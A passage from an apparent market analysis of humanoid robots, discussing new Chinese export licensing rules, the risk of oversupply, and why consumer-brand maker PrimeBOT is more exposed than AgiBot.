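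Exports could absorb some of any surplus, but exporting is about to get harder. From 29 December 2026, companies will need a Chinese licence to sell joints, robot software and large legged robots abroad, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. The Q1 may be small enough to fall outside the rule on legged robots.

Production can accelerate even as a market becomes oversupplied. Factories usually produce fastest just before they discover that they have made too much, and shipments to dealers look healthy until the dealers stop reordering. The case for a glut in humanoids so far rests on spare capacity and nervous investors, while shipments are still rising, so I would not call it a glut yet. PrimeBOT is more exposed to oversupply than most robot makers because a consumer brand has to stock its shops before it knows how many people will buy, whereas AgiBot can build a robot when a factory orders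 one.
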